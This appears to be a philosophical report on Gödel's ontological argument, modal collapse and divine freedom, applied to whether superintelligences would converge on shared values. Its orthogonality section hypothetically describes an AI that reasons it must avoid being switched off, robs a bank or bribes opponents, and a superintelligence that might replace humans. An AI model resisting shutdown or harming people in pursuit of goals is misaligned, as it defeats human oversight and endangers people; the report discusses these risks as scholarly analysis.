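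Fitting keeps both halves of axiom 1 but applies "positive" to a property's *extension*, whereas Scott applies it to the *intension*. The intension is the concept, such as being the tallest person in the room. The extension is the set of things that fall under the concept in a given world, which might contain only Maria in one world and only Tom in another.

If it rained in Bergen, the extension of "being such that it rained in Bergen" is the set of everything. God's essence entails only that God belongs to this set. God also belongs to it in worlds where Bergen stayed dry, so nothing follows about the weather there.

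The drawback is that two concepts that happen to apply to the same things can no longer differ in positivity. Suppose that exactly one being is perfectly just and that it also happens to be the only maker of Saturn. "Perfectly just" and "maker of Saturn" then have the same extension, so either both are positive or neither is. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that justice is a perfection because of what justice is.

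### What an ultrafilter is

Both repairs change the structure of the positive properties, which mathematicians recognise as an *ultrafilter*. An ultrafilter is a selection of properties that meets four conditions:

- It contains exactly one of each property and its opposite.
- If it contains two properties, it contains their combination.
- If it contains a property, it contains whatever that property entails.
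- It never contains the empty property, which nothing has.

Suppose that there are only three people, Ann, Ben and Cy, and that a property is the set of people who have it. There are eight such sets, which form four pairs of opposites. Ann belongs to four of the sets: {Ann}, {Ann, Ben}, {Ann, Cy} and {Ann, Ben, Cy}. These include exactly one set from each pair. Any two of them overlap in a set that contains Ann, and adding people to any of them gives a set that also contains her. So the four sets form an ultrafilter, and Ann *generates* it, because it consists of exactly the properties she has. In Gödel's theory, God generates the positive properties in the same way.

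When there are finitely many things, each ultrafilter is generated by some individual. With infinitely many, there may be no such individual. For example, consider the properties of being greater than 10, greater than 1,000, and so on for every natural number. Any two of these are compatible, and some ultrafilter contains them all, but no number is greater than every number. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, uses an ultrafilter of this kind to build a model in which nothing is Godlike, yet Gödel's repaired axioms are true as long as only finitely many positive properties combine at a time. Gödel needed his footnote, or axiom 3 in its place, to rule out such models.

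### The dispute of 2026

In a 2026 article, Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes argued that the ultrafilter itself causes the collapse. In a passage that Benzmüller quotes, they say that every argument leads to the collapse if it treats the positive properties as an ultrafilter and God as the being that generates it. They also argue that weakening the axioms to avoid the collapse means giving up the generator, which leaves a God who is less than absolutely maximal. If they are right, the problem is much deeper than one badly chosen axiom, because nothing would be contingent under any theory that classifies every property as a perfection or not and describes a being with all the perfections.

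They reach this view partly by setting possible worlds aside and studying the ultrafilter as an ordinary set of sets. Benzmüller objects that this changes the subject. With only one set of individuals and no alternatives to it, truth and necessity are already the same, so they cannot collapse into each other. Restoring the possible worlds raises the question of whether the ultrafilter is the same in every world. An ultrafilter in Benzmüller's sense meets the four conditions in each world separately, with each property judged by which things have it in that world. Those conditions allow different worlds to have different ultrafilters.

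### Two worlds and one individual

Benzmüller's counterexample is small enough to check by hand. It has two possible worlds, one rainy and one dry, each possible relative to the other, so S5 holds. One individual, e, exists in both. Two properties can differ only in whether e has them in each world, so there are just four:

| Property | Does e have it in the dry world? | Does e have it in the rainy world? |
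|---|---|---|
| Being identical to itself | Yes | Yes |
| Being such that it is raining | No | Yes |
| Being such that it is not raining | Yes | No |
| Being different from itself | No | No |

Let a property be positive in a world exactly when e has it there. The first and last rows are opposites, and so are the middle two. In each world e has exactly one property from each pair, so exactly one from each pair is positive. If e has two properties, it also has their combination and whatever they entail. It never has the empty property in the last row. The positive properties therefore form an ultrafilter in each world.

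The individual e is Godlike in both worlds because it has every positive property in each. It is the only Godlike being, it exists in every possible world, and it generates the ultrafilter in each. All of Odifreddi and Gomes's conditions are met, but modal collapse does not follow, because in the rainy world it is raining and might not have been.

The model satisfies the first three of Scott's axioms but not the last two. Rigidity fails because the property of being such that it is raining is positive in the rainy world but not in the dry one. Axiom 5 fails for the same reason that the number 8 lacked necessary existence. In the rainy world, the essence of e is being such that it is raining, since e has this property and it entails e's only other property. Nothing has that essence in the dry world. So e exists in every possible world but lacks necessary existence in Gödel's sense.

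A program that searches for counterexamples found the model, and Benzmüller then wrote it out and proved every claim about it in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant also used to check Gewirth's argument. The model derives from a simplified theory in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020), which takes the ultrafilter as an axiom and so doesn't need rigidity or axiom 5. God's existence follows almost at once in that theory, because being Godlike is a positive property and every positive property has an instance in every world.

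But avoiding the collapse in this way makes the argument much less persuasive. Gödel tried to use only premises about what could have a positive property, whereas this theory assumes that something actually has each one. An even shorter version in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller, 2022) has the same weakness. Its three premises are that being different from oneself is not positive, that being Godlike is positive, and that any property shared by everything that has a given positive property is also positive. Suppose there is no Godlike being. Then it is trivially true that every Godlike being is different from itself, so being different from oneself is positive, which contradicts the first premise. The logic is sound, but an atheist who accepts the first two premises has an obvious reason to reject the third.

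### Collapse and rigidity

Benzmüller also proves what has to be added to the ultrafilter to produce the collapse. If the positive properties form an ultrafilter in every world, then

(p → □p for every p) if and only if (P(φ) → □P(φ) for every φ)

so modal collapse and rigidity are equivalent. The proof needs no premises about essence or necessary existence, and it works in the weakest standard modal logic. It doesn't even need a Godlike being.

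One direction is immediate. "φ is positive" is itself a proposition, so if every truth is necessary and φ is positive, then φ is necessarily positive. The other direction starts from the observation that being such that p is positive in exactly the worlds where p is true. In a world where p is false, nothing has this property, and an ultrafilter excludes empty properties. In a world where p is true, nothing has the opposite property, so the ultrafilter excludes that one and has to contain the first. Now suppose that p is true here:

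1. Being such that p is positive here.
2. By rigidity, it is positive in every possible world.
3. It is positive only where p is true.
4. So p is true in every possible world.

The first axiom thus requires that, for every property, either it or its negation is positive. This includes properties that are really about the weather, and rigidity makes the answer the same in every possible world. In Anderson's version, neither such a property nor its negation is positive. In the two-world model, one of them is positive in each world, but which one depends on the weather there.

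The equivalence holds only for theories in which the ultrafilter consists of intensions and, for every proposition p, there is a property of being such that p. Fitting's positive properties are rigid and form an ultrafilter, but they are extensions, so there is no collapse. The philosopher Srećko Kovač also keeps rigidity and Gödel's other axioms, but blocks the collapse by not counting "being such that it rained" as a property. That restriction has some appeal, since the phrase describes the morning in Bergen rather than the thing that supposedly has the property.

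Odifreddi and Gomes can reply that by "the ultrafilter" they meant a rigid selection, one that is the same in every world. Benzmüller concedes that their thesis is then correct for intensions. The remaining dispute is whether rigidity is part of the idea of an ultrafilter or a further assumption. The two-world model favours Benzmüller's view that it is a further assumption, since the model meets all four conditions without rigidity. But this doesn't help Gödel, whose axioms include rigidity.

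Gödel couldn't easily drop the axiom either. He described positive properties as positive in a moral and aesthetic sense, "independent of the accidental structure of the world". If justice is a perfection, it should be one in every possible world. But in the two-world model, being such that it is raining is a perfection only in the world where it rains. The model proves that the ultrafilter doesn't cause the collapse by itself, but hardly anyone would accept it as an account of perfection. Someone who wants to keep rigidity and avoid the collapse would do better to follow Anderson, Fitting or Kovač.

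### A smaller God?

Odifreddi and Gomes also charge that the repairs diminish God. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller made a similar complaint earlier in 2026. They argue that Anderson's and Fitting's changes can shrink the set of positive properties, so that one that has all of them may no longer be the greatest conceivable being. On their reading, Gödel wanted an absolutely infinite God and a single all-inclusive world, and accepted the collapse as part of this.

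Benzmüller's later paper is more favourable to the repairs. For each world, we can fix the list of things that have a property there and ask whether being on that list is positive. In both Anderson's and Fitting's theories, the properties that pass this test still form an ultrafilter in every world, and being Godlike still generates it. In Anderson's theory, for example, the property of being such that it rained passes in a world where it rained, because everything is on the list. It fails in a world where it did not rain, because the list is empty. The ultrafilter therefore varies from world to world, as it must if there is to be no modal collapse.

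Benzmüller adds that God's maximality here is relative to whatever the theory counts as positive, so God could be maximal in a theory that leaves out properties that matter. Whether a repair makes God less great therefore depends on which properties it removes. Anderson's repair removes, among others, the property of being such that it rained in Bergen, and it is hard to see why a being would be less great if that were not one of its perfections.

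## Would perfectly rational agents have any choice left?

Gödel's axioms lead to modal collapse by way of odd properties, such as being such that it rained in Bergen, and changing an axiom avoids the collapse. An older argument reaches the same result by assuming only that a perfect being always does what is best. Convergence claims rely on a similar assumption. If reason fixes what every superintelligence should want, and every superintelligence follows reason, perhaps none of them could have acted differently.

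### The best of all possible worlds

Leibniz held that God considered every way a world could be and made the best one. This creates an obvious difficulty:

1. Necessarily, God exists and makes the best possible world.
2. Exactly one world is the best, and no other could have been.
3. So God necessarily makes that world.
4. So everything in it, down to the last raindrop, is necessary.

Baruch Spinoza thought there was a reason for everything that exists and for everything that doesn't, and he accepted that nothing could have been otherwise. Leibniz tried to avoid this conclusion by saying that other worlds are possible in themselves, because their descriptions contain no contradiction. On this view, they are like the legal moves that a perfect chess program never plays. But if the program had to exist and had to play the best move, there would be no possible world in which it played any other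 move. Leibniz's reply therefore works only if "possible" means something like "legal".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* points out that the one remaining world would be the "best" only trivially, because it would have no rivals. The entry distinguishes this total collapse from a partial one, in which several worlds tie for best and only the inferior ones are impossible. Plantinga accepts a still milder claim, that all possible worlds are very good because God would never make any other kind. Theodore Guleserian turned this into an argument for atheism. It seems obvious that there could have been a worse world than any a perfect God would make, and if so, no such God exists necessarily.

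### Does everything have a reason?

Spinoza's reason for accepting necessity was the *principle of sufficient reason*, which says that every truth has an explanation. Peter van Inwagen argued in 1983 that the principle leads to collapse without any help from God's goodness. Pruss (2009), in *Modal Fatalism*, calls the argument "influential and elegant". Spelled out a little, it runs:

1. Suppose that every truth has a sufficient reason, which both explains it and guarantees it.
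2. Let p be the conjunction of all contingent truths, and let q be its sufficient reason.
3. If q were necessary, p would be necessary too, because q guarantees it. But p is contingent, so q is as well.
4. So q is one of the truths that make up p.
5. Whatever explains p explains each of its parts, so q explains itself, which is absurd for a contingent truth.
6. So if the principle is true, there are no contingent truths.

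One reply, in *The Principle of Sufficient Reason Defended* (2016), is that p doesn't exist. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that any collection has more sub-collections than members. If each sub-collection yields a contingent truth of its own, no collection can contain every contingent truth. *The Paradox of Sufficient Reason* (2016) also suggests that there may be too many contingent truths to combine, rather than none at all. Other philosophers reject the fifth step, denying that explaining a conjunction always explains each part.

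Convergence claims don't need van Inwagen's principle, because the principle concerns explanations of facts and convergence claims concern reasons for wanting and doing things. Someone could believe that there is one correct set of values and also that a particular atom decayed at noon for no reason.

### Rowe's dilemma

Rowe argues in *Can God Be Free?* that if there is a best world, a perfectly good God had no choice but to create it, so God didn't create it freely and we have no reason to thank him.

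Many philosophers answer that freedom doesn't always require alternatives. On their view, God is free because nothing outside him compels him and he sees clearly what there is most reason to do. Wes Morriston replies with an imaginary woman called Bonnie Chance, who comes into existence by accident with a nature that prevents her from choosing anything irrational or immoral. Morriston thinks she is plainly not free, since her nature determines her choices. Keller, in *On Perfect Goodness*, adds that someone who does the best thing freely deserves more credit than a being that could do nothing else.

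A superintelligence whose makers had successfully built it to be good would be rather like Bonnie. The people living alongside it would care much less about whether it deserved praise than about whether it might kill them, so they would welcome its inability to choose otherwise. Rowe's complaint about freedom is therefore more serious for religion than for convergence claims.

Robert Adams denies that God has to create the best world. A man who breeds goldfish does nothing wrong, even if he could have bred dogs, which Adams considers more excellent. Similarly, God could create a lesser world full of happy creatures who would not have existed in the best one, and nobody would have grounds for complaint. Rowe answers that this shows at most that God would do no wrong, and that a being that could have done better would still not be unsurpassably good.

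There may be no best world at all, and this seems to be the more common view among philosophers of religion today. It leads to a different argument against God:

1. Necessarily, God makes some world (even if it contains nothing but God).
2. For every world that God could make, there is a better one that God could make instead.
3. So whatever God makes, God could have made something better.
4. So whatever God does, God could have acted better.
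5. So God is not perfectly good.

Leibniz was certain that God exists, so he took reasoning like this to show that there must be a best world. Rowe did not share that certainty, and he took the same reasoning as evidence against God's existence.

The disputed step is from the third line to the fourth. Suppose a billionaire promises to give a hospital as many dollars as the number you write down. You could always write a larger number, but you have to stop somewhere. If you treated "a larger number would be better" as a reason against every number, you would never write one, and the hospital would get nothing. So you have good reason to leave that consideration out. The philosopher Joseph Raz calls this kind of reason *exclusionary*. Bruce Langtry concludes that an agent in this position should choose something comfortably good enough, and that no choice would be morally better. This seems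 right to the extent that nobody can be at fault for failing to do the impossible. But it leaves open how much is enough, and two equally good agents might write very different numbers.

### A God without parts

A recent, disputed argument for collapse starts instead from *divine simplicity*, the doctrine that God has no parts of any kind. Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas all held it. On this doctrine, God is identical to his power and to his one eternal act. Ryan Mullins argues that God's act of creation must then be as necessary as God, and so must everything he creates.

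Tomaszewski (2018), in *Collapsing the modal collapse argument*, replies that a common form of this argument is invalid. Eight is necessarily even, and eight is the number of planets, but the number of planets is not necessarily even. Similarly, "God's act of creation" may describe God only in worlds where he creates something. However, Waldrop (2022), in *Modal Collapse and Modal Fallacies*, shows how to repair the argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Simplicity* judges that Tomaszewski's charge "has not held up well under scrutiny."

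Schmid (2021), in *The fruitful death of modal collapse arguments*, gives a valid version. Let D be the existence of the very act by which God made our universe, and U the existence of our universe. Then:

□D

□(D → U)

so □U

Believers in divine simplicity have to accept the first line, because they hold that this act is identical to God. To avoid the conclusion, they must reject the second line and say that the same God, in exactly the same state, could have been followed by a different universe or by none.

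*From Modal Collapse to Providential Collapse* (Schmid 2022) argues that this answer leaves God without control over creation. If God is exactly the same in every possible world, nothing within God can make it true that he intended *this* universe. It must be true partly because this universe exists. But this universe is supposed to exist because God intended it, so the explanation is circular. *Aquinas on Providence, Control, and Divine Simplicity* (Echavarría 2025) replies that God can control his fundamental goals without settling every detail in advance. *The Modal Collapse Objection to Divine Simplicity* (Knežević) surveys 22 papers on the subject and concludes that each reply only moves the contingency to a new place, with some drawback.

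### When would reason fix everything?

An objector might say that convergence claims lead to collapse too. The comparison that follows is this report's own. It replaces Gödel's "positive" with "endorsed by reason". Three conditions are then enough for a collapse:

| Condition | On positive properties | On reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of a property and its opposite, exactly one is positive. | Reason settles every question: of a property and its opposite, it endorses exactly one. |
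| Rigidity | A positive property is positive in every possible world. | The verdicts of reason are the same in all circumstances. |
| Success | A property that nothing has is never positive. | Reason never endorses a property that nothing has. |

The first two conditions on reason are Gödel's axioms in Scott's version, and the third follows from the full set of axioms. If all three conditions hold in every possible world, the collapse follows as it did for positive properties. For example, if it is raining in Bergen, reason has to endorse the property of being such that it is raining there. By rigidity and success, it is then raining there in every possible world.

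But the conditions are extremely strong. Completeness requires reason to recommend either rain or no rain. It would be more natural to say that reason is neutral about rain, much as Anderson says that some properties are neither positive nor negative. Success is even harder to believe, because reason presumably recommends honesty even in a world where everybody lies. In Gödel's theory, no perfection is ever missing because a being with every perfection exists in every possible world, but no such being guarantees that what reason recommends comes true.

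Rigidity sounds more reasonable, but it can mean either that the same conditional rule holds in every possible world or that the same action is right in every one. A believer in universal values needs only the first. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" may be good advice in every possible world, even though "take an umbrella" is good advice only in those where it is raining.

Suppose that every superintelligence wanted to prevent disease. One might drain swamps because its planet had malaria, while another built sewers because its planet had cholera. In symbols, let S be the existence of a particular superintelligence, V its having certain values, C its circumstances and A its doing a certain act. A strong convergence claim, together with perfect rationality, gives us

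□(S → V)

□((V ∧ C) → A)

so □((S ∧ C) → A)

The act is necessary *given* the superintelligence and its circumstances. To conclude that the act is necessary in itself (□A), we would also have to assume that the superintelligence had to exist (□S) and had to be in those circumstances (□C). Almost nobody who defends a convergence claim believes either. Modal collapse is therefore no objection to the view that all advanced minds would share one set of values. It counts only against much stronger claims, such as that reason alone determines everything such minds do, whatever their situation.

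### Three goals, two of them equally good

A milder version of the objection is a more serious problem. If an argument fixes every value, no aims are optional. Two perfectly rational beings could never differ the way a composer and a mathematician do, each admiring the other's life and neither making a mistake. Most people think such differences are possible, which isn't proof but is a reason to doubt any argument that rules them out.

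Suppose that a superintelligence has met all its obligations and has a spare galaxy. Reason ranks three final goals it might adopt, and gives composing music a score of 10, exploring mathematics 10, and making paperclips 1. A perfectly rational agent would never choose paperclips, but it might choose either of the others:

□ not paperclips, ◇ music, ◇ mathematics

This is partial convergence, since all such agents avoid the worst goal but needn't choose the same goal. If two agents each broke the tie at random, they would agree half the time. Over ten separate ties like this, they would agree on all ten only once in 1,024 times.

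Swinburne's rule has the same structure. It says that God does the best act, or one of the equal best, or otherwise a good one. *Freedom, human and divine* (Mawson, 2005) also defines perfect goodness as doing the best or the "joint best". In Mawson's example, a friend has three job offers. Two are from universities where she could do equally good work, and the third is from a government agency she is morally obliged not to join. A perfectly good person who knew all this would turn down the agency, but we couldn't predict which university she would choose.

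A small improvement to either option breaks an exact tie. If mathematics scored 10.1 instead of 10, every perfectly rational agent would choose it, and convergence would be complete. Choices between incomparable options are more stable. William Mann imagines a woman called Teresa, who can either serve the dying poor in Calcutta or have a successful career in opera. Neither life seems better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* would make opera the right choice. If music and mathematics are like this, small improvements to one won't remove the choice between them.

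If there is no best option, agents may differ even more. They might all want to create happy lives and agree that more is better, yet one could stop at a billion and another at a trillion. An argument for convergence would show at most that each will reach some acceptable minimum.

Anyone who argues that superintelligences would agree on everything therefore has to show that reason ranks all their options, without ties or gaps, and that one option always comes top. None of the arguments from moral knowledge or from agency shows this. Gewirth's principle, for example, would require every agent to respect others' freedom and well-being, but one agent could do that and spend the rest of its time on music while another spent it on something else.

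### Could the pact have acted otherwise?

Alexander's merged superentity is a special case because he thinks it had to exist. His universes are all real, so they all belong to a single possible world, in the sense used here, rather than being separate possible worlds. But he thinks mathematics determines what is in the collection of universes, so the collection would be the same in every possible world. That makes both □S and □C true, and everything the pact does is then necessary.

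The mathematical multiverse causes this collapse, which would happen even if no universe contained a superintelligence. Alexander could accept it, as Spinoza would have, and add that "it might have stayed dry in Bergen" means only that a city very like Bergen stays dry in some other universe. He could also borrow a distinction from the medieval Islamic philosopher Ibn Sina (Avicenna), who held that God creates by necessity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, God is necessary in himself, while everything else is necessary only through something else. The pact's acts could likewise be necessary and still depend on its values and on the contents of each universe. This preserves the difference between a cause and its effects, but it does not make the effects contingent.

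None of this makes the pact useless. People rely on a calculator precisely because it has to give the right answer.

Suppose that the pact existed in every possible world but that the contents of the universes varied. Its values would be the same everywhere, but its acts could differ with the circumstances. A policy of protecting any civilisation it finds would require it to act in some worlds but not in others. Believers in a simple God can't give this answer so easily. God is supposed to have made everything else, so there were no circumstances for the act of creation to respond to.

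### What would break a tie?

Swinburne thinks that God chooses freely between options that are tied for best and that nothing determines which one he picks. Edward Wierenga objects that God would then be free "only when it does not matter what he does". Mark Wynn worries that a God who picked arbitrarily among equally good creatures would have no special attachment to the ones he picked, whereas Christians believe that God rejoices in human beings in particular, including the very people who exist. Wynn suggests that God may have preferences that don't simply follow how good things are.

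Swinburne answers that attributing preferences to God only moves the arbitrariness from God's choices into his nature. Unexplained preferences also make the hypothesis that God exists less simple and so, by Swinburne's standards, less probable. God does have a reason for whatever he chooses, which is that it is good, but he would have had an equally strong reason to choose the other option. Brian Leftow defends preferences by arguing that acting on them is more rational than ignoring them and choosing arbitrarily.

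When reason leaves several options open, a machine would need some other way to choose, unless it had the kind of free will that Swinburne attributes to God. An ordinary program might take the first option in its list or pick one at random. It might also have a slight preference left over from its training. Swinburne's objection to preferences doesn't apply here, because the case for a machine's existence doesn't depend on its being the simplest explanation of the universe. Its makers could even deliberately give it preferences that applied only when reason didn't settle the choice.

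Those preferences might matter more than the values that all such machines shared. Suppose that a world of happy humans and a world of equally happy replacements are equally good. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have no reason to favour either. Even if we could prove that it would do one of the best things available, we would not know whether it would keep us or replace us. That would depend on whether it had the kind of attachment to existing people that Wynn attributes to God.

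## What is assumed when a mind is called perfect or fully rational?

In the example of the spare galaxy, composing music had a score of 10 by the standard of reason and making paperclips had a score of 1, so no perfectly rational agent chose paperclips. This result depended entirely on the scores, which the example did not justify. If the scores were swapped, no perfectly rational agent would choose to compose.

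Arguments about perfect beings often start from a standard of perfection that already includes the feature they are meant to establish, such as kindness. The conclusion then follows, but a doubter learns only what the person arguing admires. A critic who makes this objection only has to claim that this standard needed an argument and didn't get one, not that all standards are arbitrary.

### Which properties are positive?

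Gödel's axioms leave the standard almost completely open. They name no positive properties apart from being Godlike and existing necessarily. They only restrict how the positive properties fit together, and many selections meet those restrictions. With three people, Ann, Ben and Cy, the four sets that contain Ann form an ultrafilter, but so do the four that contain Ben and the four that contain Cy, so the restrictions don't determine whose properties are the perfections.

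Parker makes a similar point in *How Gödelian Ontological Arguments Fail*, using a simplified argument by the philosopher Alexander Pruss. The argument keeps Gödel's rules about opposites and entailment and adds that necessary existence and essential omnipotence are positive. If we instead count as positive "existing necessarily", "being essentially a nine-legged frog" and whatever follows from them, no contradiction follows in any standard logic. Pruss's rules therefore seem to hold, and by his reasoning there must be a nine-legged frog.

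We can't assume that being a frog and existing necessarily are compatible just because they sound compatible. By the S5 rule, a necessarily existing frog is possible only if there is one in every possible world. Otherwise, the properties conflict and the rules don't hold. So nobody can check the rules without first finding out whether such a frog exists. Parker thinks the same is true of necessary existence and omnipotence.

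Pruss has tried to give "positive" more content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses five of his proposals and tests them on necessary omnipotence, which many atheists think nothing could have. An impossible property trivially implies everything, including every defect, so these atheists can reject it under each proposal:

| Proposal | A property is positive if... | What an atheist who thinks omnipotence impossible can answer |
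|---|---|---|
| Comparison | anything is better for having it than for lacking it. | Nothing could be better for having what nothing can have. |
| Excellence | having it never detracts from a thing's excellence, and lacking it does. | An impossible property brings every defect with it. |
| Anti-negativity | its opposite is negative. | Everything has to lack omnipotence, so lacking it is no fault. |
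| Leibniz | it follows from simple, absolute qualities. | Qualities that can occur together never imply an impossible one. |
| No limitations | it implies no limitation, and its opposite does. | An impossible property implies every limitation. |

A believer who thinks omnipotence is possible can give the opposite answer in every row. So both sides must decide whether omnipotence is possible before they can apply any of the definitions, even though the argument was meant to settle that question.

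The comparison proposal also faces an objection that Oppy raises against a similar definition in *Pruss's Ontological Arguments*. Being wise implies being either wise or cruel, so if wisdom is positive, Gödel's second axiom makes "wise or cruel" positive too. But having this property hardly makes a fool better if he has it only because he is cruel.

Oppy also constructs a parallel argument in which an atheist chooses the standard. A property is *natural* if having it implies nothing supernatural but lacking it does. Natural properties seem to obey the same two rules as positive ones. To an atheist, "living in a world without a necessary God" is plainly natural. By Pruss's reasoning, something could have this property, so God possibly doesn't exist, and by S5 he doesn't exist at all. A believer will reply that nothing could live in such a world, so the property is impossible and therefore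 implies everything, including supernatural things. Atheists make the same kind of reply to Pruss. Pruss claims only that his argument makes theism somewhat more probable, but Oppy concludes that neither argument changes the probabilities.

Even an agreed list of perfections would not establish convergence, because a property may be good to have but bad to have necessarily. Pruss, in *A Gödelian Ontological Argument Defended*, gives the example of creating a horse from nothing. Doing this seems positive, but a being that did it essentially could not refrain from making a horse. The same is true of some virtues in machines. Keeping promises is admirable, but a mind that could not break a promise might keep an appointment instead of saving a city from fire. A convergence claim must therefore show that an ideal mind would have to do something, not just that it would do it.

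### Two senses of "intelligent"

Words like "intelligent", "rational" and "advanced" can also contain a hidden standard. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational for having this desire. Economists usually don't assess desires, so they may consider the grass-counter as rational as anyone else.

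Being intelligent in a *thick* sense includes having worthwhile goals, while in a *thin* sense it requires only skill at achieving goals. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* deliberately uses the thin sense and suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word, because "intelligence" has too many connotations.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse people who warn about AI of changing the meaning of the word halfway through. They reduce the warning to this argument:

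1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means different things in each. In the first it means *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes, so they try using each meaning throughout.

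If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone who grew up wanting only to count sand, for example, could come to think it a waste of a life. A mind that surpassed us in general intelligence should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they only evaluate moves on the board. A dangerous program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of such thoughts could never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. Any limit on what it could think about seems arbitrary to them.

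They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who finds good ways of following orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war and is flexible about the means, so she resembles a very good instrumental reasoner more than someone who has questioned her final goal.

### Häggström's reply

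Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could consider whether promises matter, because it could consider anything we can. But considering a thought is different from concluding it is true. To decide whether one goal is better than another, the machine also needs a criterion. A paperclip-maker considering whether to care about ecosystems instead would ask which choice led to more paperclips, and would usually find that keeping its goal did.

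Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip-maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip-maker rewrites its final goal at once because obeying will lead to more paperclips.

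This is a good answer to where to draw the line, because the machine can think about any goal and even change its own without going beyond instrumental reasoning. Häggström also says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a counterexample. That is less convincing, because moral insight might help a machine advise people and also change what the machine wanted. His reply also assumes, as he accepts, that the Moral Realism Tall Order is false.

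Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would, by definition, be able to reflect on its goals. But we can't predict the result without knowing what the machine would count as a reason to change them, and the term "general intelligence" doesn't specify that.

### The same charge in reverse

Müller and Cannon direct their charge at people who fear AI, but it applies equally well to people who expect intelligence to make machines good. Consider this argument:

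1. People may one day build a superintelligent machine.
2. A truly intelligent mind has worthwhile goals.
3. So that machine would have worthwhile goals.

Each premise can sound reasonable by itself, but no single meaning of "intelligent" supports both:

| Meaning of "intelligent" | People may build such a mind | Such a mind has worthwhile goals |
|---|---|---|
| Thin: very good at achieving goals | Progress in AI is evidence for this. | This is the claim in dispute. |
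| Thick: very good at achieving goals, and has worthwhile ones | Progress in capability is not enough to support this. | This is true by definition. |

With the thick meaning, the second premise is certain but tells us nothing about the machines that people are actually building.

Bostrom chose the thin meaning because he wanted to predict what different systems would do, whether or not their behaviour was justified. He allows that there may be moral facts that move every fully rational agent. A very intelligent machine might still not be moved by them, because it might lack some other faculty that full rationality requires.

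The thick meaning can be hard to notice. In the argument for Alexander's pact, every *sane* superintelligence joins, so a critic should ask whether refusing would show insanity or only unusual aims. Smith's *ideal* agent raises a similar question, though he at least argues for the desires he includes in the ideal. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the argument from instrumental reasons, which requires only skill at achieving goals.

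### Do all the perfections fit together?

A standard of perfection usually includes several virtues, and those who use it tend to assume that one being could have them all in full. Leibniz saw that this needs proof, and objected that Descartes's argument from perfection fails unless a supremely perfect being is possible. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics*, he says that a property is a perfection only if it has a highest degree, which excludes number and shape.

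Late in 1676 Leibniz met Spinoza several times and showed him a proof that the perfections are compatible. According to *Leibniz and the Possibility of God's Existence* (2008), it assumed that perfections are simple, affirmative qualities, and that every necessary truth is either self-evident or open to proof. The reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Suppose that two perfections, A and B, could not belong to the same being.
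2. Then "nothing has both A and B" is a necessary truth, so it is either self-evident or provable.
3. It isn't self-evident.
4. To prove it, one would have to break A or B into parts and find something in one that denies something in the other.
5. But A and B are simple and affirmative, so they have no parts and deny nothing.
6. So A and B are compatible.

Under the assumption about necessary truths, any conflict between two perfections could be proved. But neither this assumption nor the one about simplicity is obviously true. Red and green both look simple and affirmative, yet nothing can be both red and green all over. Leibniz could reply that colours only look simple, but then the perfections may only look simple too. Knowledge doesn't even look simple, since knowing something seems to involve both believing it and being right. The 2008 paper argues that Leibniz's assumptions undermine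 the necessary existence of the kind of God that believers worship.

Gödel hinted at a similar approach, on which positive properties are those that can be built up without using "not". Parker quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who calls it a "controversial assumption" that only negation can make properties conflict. Parker thinks the assumption is false, because the frog's two properties conflict though neither contains a "not".

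A premise that looks purely logical can also imply that the perfections are compatible. Pruss assumes that whatever follows from a positive property is positive. Oppy extends this to whatever follows from a *set* of positive properties, and argues that Pruss's reasons support both versions equally. The extended version immediately makes all the perfections compatible. If they conflicted, having all but one of them would imply lacking the last, so lacking it would be positive, which the rule about opposites forbids. A reader of Pruss's blog wondered whether this was so quick that it begged the question against atheism. Pruss (2012) replied that he remembered not being convinced that the reasons for Oppy's version were as strong as those for his own.

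### Could one mind have every cognitive virtue?

A superintelligence only has to outdo humans by a wide margin, so it doesn't need the highest degree of anything. But arguments about a *fully* rational or ideal mind assume that each cognitive virtue has a highest degree and that one mind could reach all of them.

Some of these virtues compete, such as believing truths and avoiding errors. Suppose a mind considers 100 claims, each 90% likely given its evidence. If it believes them all, it can expect 90 truths and 10 errors. If it believes none, it makes no errors but gains no truths. More evidence would reduce the conflict, and an omniscient being wouldn't face it at all, but any mind with limited evidence has to decide how much an error matters compared with a missed truth.

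Häggström and his opponents also disagree about whether steadfastness or willingness to change one's goals is the virtue. Häggström describes a paperclip-maker's fixed focus as steadfastness, and suggests that our habit of trying out different goals may come from confusion about what we want. Müller and Cannon regard the ability to revise goals as part of general intelligence. No mind can be both perfectly steadfast about its final goals and perfectly willing to change them. A defender might combine the two into one virtue, changing one's goals exactly when there is good reason to. That removes the conflict, but the two sides would still disagree about what counts as a good reason.

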